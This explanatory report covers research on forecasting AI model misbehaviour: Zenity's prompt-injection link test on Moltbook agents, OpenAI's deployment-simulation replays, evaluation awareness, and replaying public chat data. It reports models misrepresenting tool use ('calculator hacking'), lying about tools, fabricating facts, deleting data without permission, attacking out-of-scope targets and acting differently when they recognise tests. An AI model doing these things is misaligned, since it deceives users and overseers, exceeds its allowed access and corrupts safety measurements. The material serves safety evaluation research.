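The best field evidence on Moltbook comes from Zenity Labs, which published posts containing a harmless link and recorded who followed it. In less than a week, the link received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. These visits show that some agents on the live network act on what they read. But Zenity could not calculate a failure rate because it did not know how many agents had read the posts. If each address is counted as one agent, which is only roughly right, the rate would be about half if 2,000 agents read the posts and about one in 50 if 50,000 did.

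Following a link is a normal part of browsing, and an agent that does so may be doing what its owner wants. The visits don't show that the same agents would have handed over a password. In Zenity's own trials with GPT-5.2 and Claude models, agents largely ignored posts that used simple prompt injection.

Other evidence is even more limited. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9% of the replies to attack posts as compliant, but an agent can agree with a post without acting on it. In one case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent refused every attempt to make it pass on a malicious message, including fake signs of authority and instructions hidden in images. The researchers used four kinds of attack, and even if each counts as an independent trial, four refusals are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%.

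Agents follow Moltbook's own instruction file, which their owners have set them to fetch every 30 minutes. Around 1 March, the site rewrote the file to tell agents not to post just because time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the number of posts per day then fell by 48%. This isn't prompt injection, because the owners had authorised their agents to follow the file. But it suggests that someone who gained control of the file could direct far more agents than they could with any post, and Wiz had already shown that outsiders could alter live posts on the site.

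Researchers could use Zenity's method to measure the missing obedience rate. To prepare its posts, Zenity saved copies of the real feed on its own server, replaced one post with its own text and had test agents read the altered copies. Researchers could leave the real malicious posts in place, give the agents fake files and passwords, and record what each agent read and what it then did.

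## Replaying real conversations to predict a new model's failures

Running agents on saved copies of a real feed would be a kind of *deployment simulation*, which means giving a new model the opening of real past conversations and measuring its replies. Williams and colleagues developed the method at OpenAI to forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave, and they checked the forecasts after release. It has five steps:

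1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a grading model label each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
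5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked for a recipe, complained about the answer and then asked for a cruel joke about a neighbour. The new model would read the whole exchange, including the old model's recipe, and write only the joke or a refusal. The researchers simulate a single reply because, in early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

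Because real users determine the mix of inputs, the method can find failures that nobody thought to test for. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search, which the researchers call "calculator hacking". The behaviour was new with that model, and their automated search would have found it before release. But this is only one behaviour, it was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

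### How accurate the forecasts were

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 11 kinds of harmful content, such as hate and harassment, and 9 other kinds of misbehaviour, most of them forms of dishonesty. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the software. The model was public by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the results.

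These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were very accurate. The last was off by a factor of 21 and in the wrong direction, since calculator hacking more than tripled instead of falling steeply.

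Across 20 behaviours and three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming the same rates as GPT-5.2. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 in both cases.

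Williams and colleagues predicted that their method would beat the assumption of no change, but their formal test did not support this (p = 0.66). The method's forecast was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Its average would have been better than the assumption's if one behaviour, fabricating facts, had been excluded.

The simulation did better on behaviours whose rates changed more. It beat the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change. The simulation forecast large changes for six behaviours, with GPT-5.4's rate either at least double GPT-5.2's real rate or about half of it or less. Four of these rates moved in the forecast direction and two moved the other way, so a large forecast change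 was a useful but far from reliable warning.

For changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%). OpenAI's selected prompts, on which earlier models had failed, got it right in 7 of the 13 (54%). Three of the selected prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so the prompts could not show any change. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the selected prompts in 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance.

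Selected prompts are even harder to convert into a rate. For each behaviour, the researchers fitted a line to the results of three earlier models and used it to estimate GPT-5.4's rate in real use. For non-violent wrongdoing, this estimate was 0.7 per 100,000, the simulation's forecast was 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4. The simulation was closer for six of the nine behaviours that had selected prompts.

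### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live product, or because conversations change after release. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation once GPT-5.4 was in use, this time with openings from its own conversations. The error then splits into two parts:

**forecast ÷ actual rate = (forecast ÷ simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations ÷ actual rate)**

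The first part compares old and new conversations in the same simulated environment, and the second compares that environment with the live product. Errors in the two parts can cancel out. For example, if the forecast is 20 per 100,000, the simulated rate on new conversations is 10 and the actual rate is 20, the forecast matches the actual rate even though each part is off by a factor of two.

The largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the live product. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, and they say they have since fixed this.

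The choice of conversations also matters. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more over one model's lifetime than between successive models, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been a better choice.

Some forecasting errors are consistent enough to correct. The actual rate of harassment was 1.8 times the forecast for GPT-5.1, 1.9 times for GPT-5.2 and 1.7 times for GPT-5.4. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by the average of the first two ratios gives about 68 cases per 100,000, close to the actual 63.4. Comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one also removes much of this kind of consistent error.

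OpenAI made that kind of comparison in its system card (the safety report published with a model) for GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecast that concealed uncertainty would fall by 10% and false claims of finished work by about 30%, compared with GPT-5.5. But estimates from the simulated environment were off by a median factor of 1.5. OpenAI also could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation software. Developers could avoid this problem by keeping the old version until they have the results.

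Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and use online services, and an unreleased model could do real damage. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the results of the agent's actions. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of earlier results and read-only access to online services. A judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. A judge that could not tell the two apart would choose the simulated one 50% of the time.

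OpenAI used this method to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave as a coding agent for OpenAI staff. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took serious unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company. This test was easier than forecasting from GPT-5.5 sessions alone, because some of the conversation openings came from staff using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

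### How easily models recognise tests

Replaying real conversations also reduces *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from simulated conversations.

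The format often revealed that a conversation was a test, for example when a task was worded like an exam question or asked for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model may recognise a test when asked without thinking about it during the task, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. In tests of scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to how someone would grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. None of these tests involved social media posts. A moderation model that sees one short post at a time may have fewer clues that a post is invented, so its recognition rate may be below 99%.

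If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will understate its failure rate. Suppose a chatbot insults people in 4% of its replies when it takes a conversation to be real, and in 0.5% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the test conversations, its measured failure rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4%, or 0.85%. Writing more tests of the same kind won't bring the result closer to 4%. An older model with the same two rates that recognised only half of the tests would have a measured rate of 2.25%, so the newer model would wrongly appear much safer.

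### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Researchers can easily overestimate this effect, however, because the tests that are easiest to recognise may also give a model the least incentive to misbehave. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions when its output mentioned that its alignment was being tested, but that differences between the test environments explained the overall link between the two.

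Newer models recognise tests more often, even when the tests are built from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Astra noticed something artificial about some of the replays.

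In the same replay, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra received about 57% fewer. Openly stated awareness therefore doesn't explain why Astra did better, though unstated awareness still could. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning does.

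The system card includes results from two outside groups that found test awareness harder to rule out. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning was allowed. In one task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because awareness was high and they had little time for testing.

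Awareness of being tested could also make a test overstate failures, if a model acts carelessly because it thinks nothing is real. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges, and Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the testers could not tell how much this affected its actions.

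Evaluation awareness remains a problem in later releases. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra.

To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to change only the clues. They could give a model the same real thread twice, once as it appeared on the platform and once laid out like a test question, and compare the replies.

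### Public conversations as a substitute

Only OpenAI can replay private ChatGPT conversations. To test whether outsiders could use public conversations instead, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to the release of their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would show more of a given misbehaviour.

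Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was at most a factor of about 11. That is accurate enough to distinguish a very rare failure from a common one, but not to detect that a failure has become twice as common.

Raw forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six agent-related behaviours, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. A few extreme cases probably account for much of that figure, since the average error across all kinds of misalignment was a factor of only 3.6. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

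Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grading model raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 times to 4.0 times. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because a model's doubts are hard to detect from its answer alone.

Sheahan and Carroll compared real conversations with artificial ones. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs, so, as with the translation systems, a stress test ranked the models in nearly the same order as real text did.

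This doesn't show that WildChat can measure rare, severe failures. The researchers suggest that both rankings may largely reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or following instructions badly. They also inferred some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. An OpenAI model judged the replies, and switching to another OpenAI model barely changed the order, but the two judges could share a bias.

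### Harms too rare to appear

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

Stratified sampling could help with such failures, and OpenAI's LASER method uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to find the most useful conversations to evaluate. But no way of choosing old conversations will reveal a danger that arises only from a new feature. If a chatbot gains the ability to edit photos, for example, earlier conversations will contain few requests to undress someone in a picture. Stress tests are still needed for harms like these.

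### What a replay of social media threads would need

Collections such as @GROKSET could supply threads for a replay, but researchers would also need the requests that Grok ignored, since a new model might answer them. They would have to record who wrote each post and which post it replied to, because when someone tags a chatbot and asks "is this true?", the right reply depends on what "this" refers to.

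Simulating more than one reply is harder because other people are in the conversation. Any post that followed the old model's reply may have been a reaction to it, and may make no sense after a different reply. Language models could play the other users, but that would reintroduce synthetic text at the point where a conversation often gets worse, as when neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok in July 2025.

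The replayed conversations would have to include images, since some abusive requests to Grok look harmless without the photograph. Storing these photographs and creating new sexualised versions could harm the people in them again, so researchers might have to stop the model before it produces an image and record only whether it refused.

Live search also makes conversations hard to replay. A model that searches today's web for a rumour from last spring may find the correction, or news reports about the old model's mistake. The replay would need an archive of what was online when the user asked. The new model may also run different searches from the old one, so researchers could combine the original results with simulated ones, as OpenAI does for coding agents.

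Researchers would also have to save threads as they appear, because if the worst posts were later removed, the new model would face an easier test than the old one did.

The replay should run the whole product, including its standing instructions and how it selects posts for the model to read, because the antisemitic replies seem to have come from the software around the model. For the same reason, developers should repeat the replay whenever they change the instructions, even if the model stays the same.

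Researchers also can't use a replay to predict well how many people would see the new model's reply. They know how many saw the old reply, but a shocking new one in the same thread might spread much further.

Outsiders can check the forecast for a public chatbot, which they can't do for a private one. When a new version of Grok becomes available to them, they could replay old threads through it, publish the expected rate of toxic replies, and then count toxic replies on X over the following weeks. At the 0.09% rate found in @GROKSET, 100,000 replies would contain about 90 toxic ones. If the rate rose by half, a second sample of that size would contain about 135, a difference of three standard errors.

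A moderation model is much easier to test by replay because it doesn't take part in the conversation. Researchers can run it on a labelled random sample of recent posts. The main uncertainty is how users will respond to the new model.
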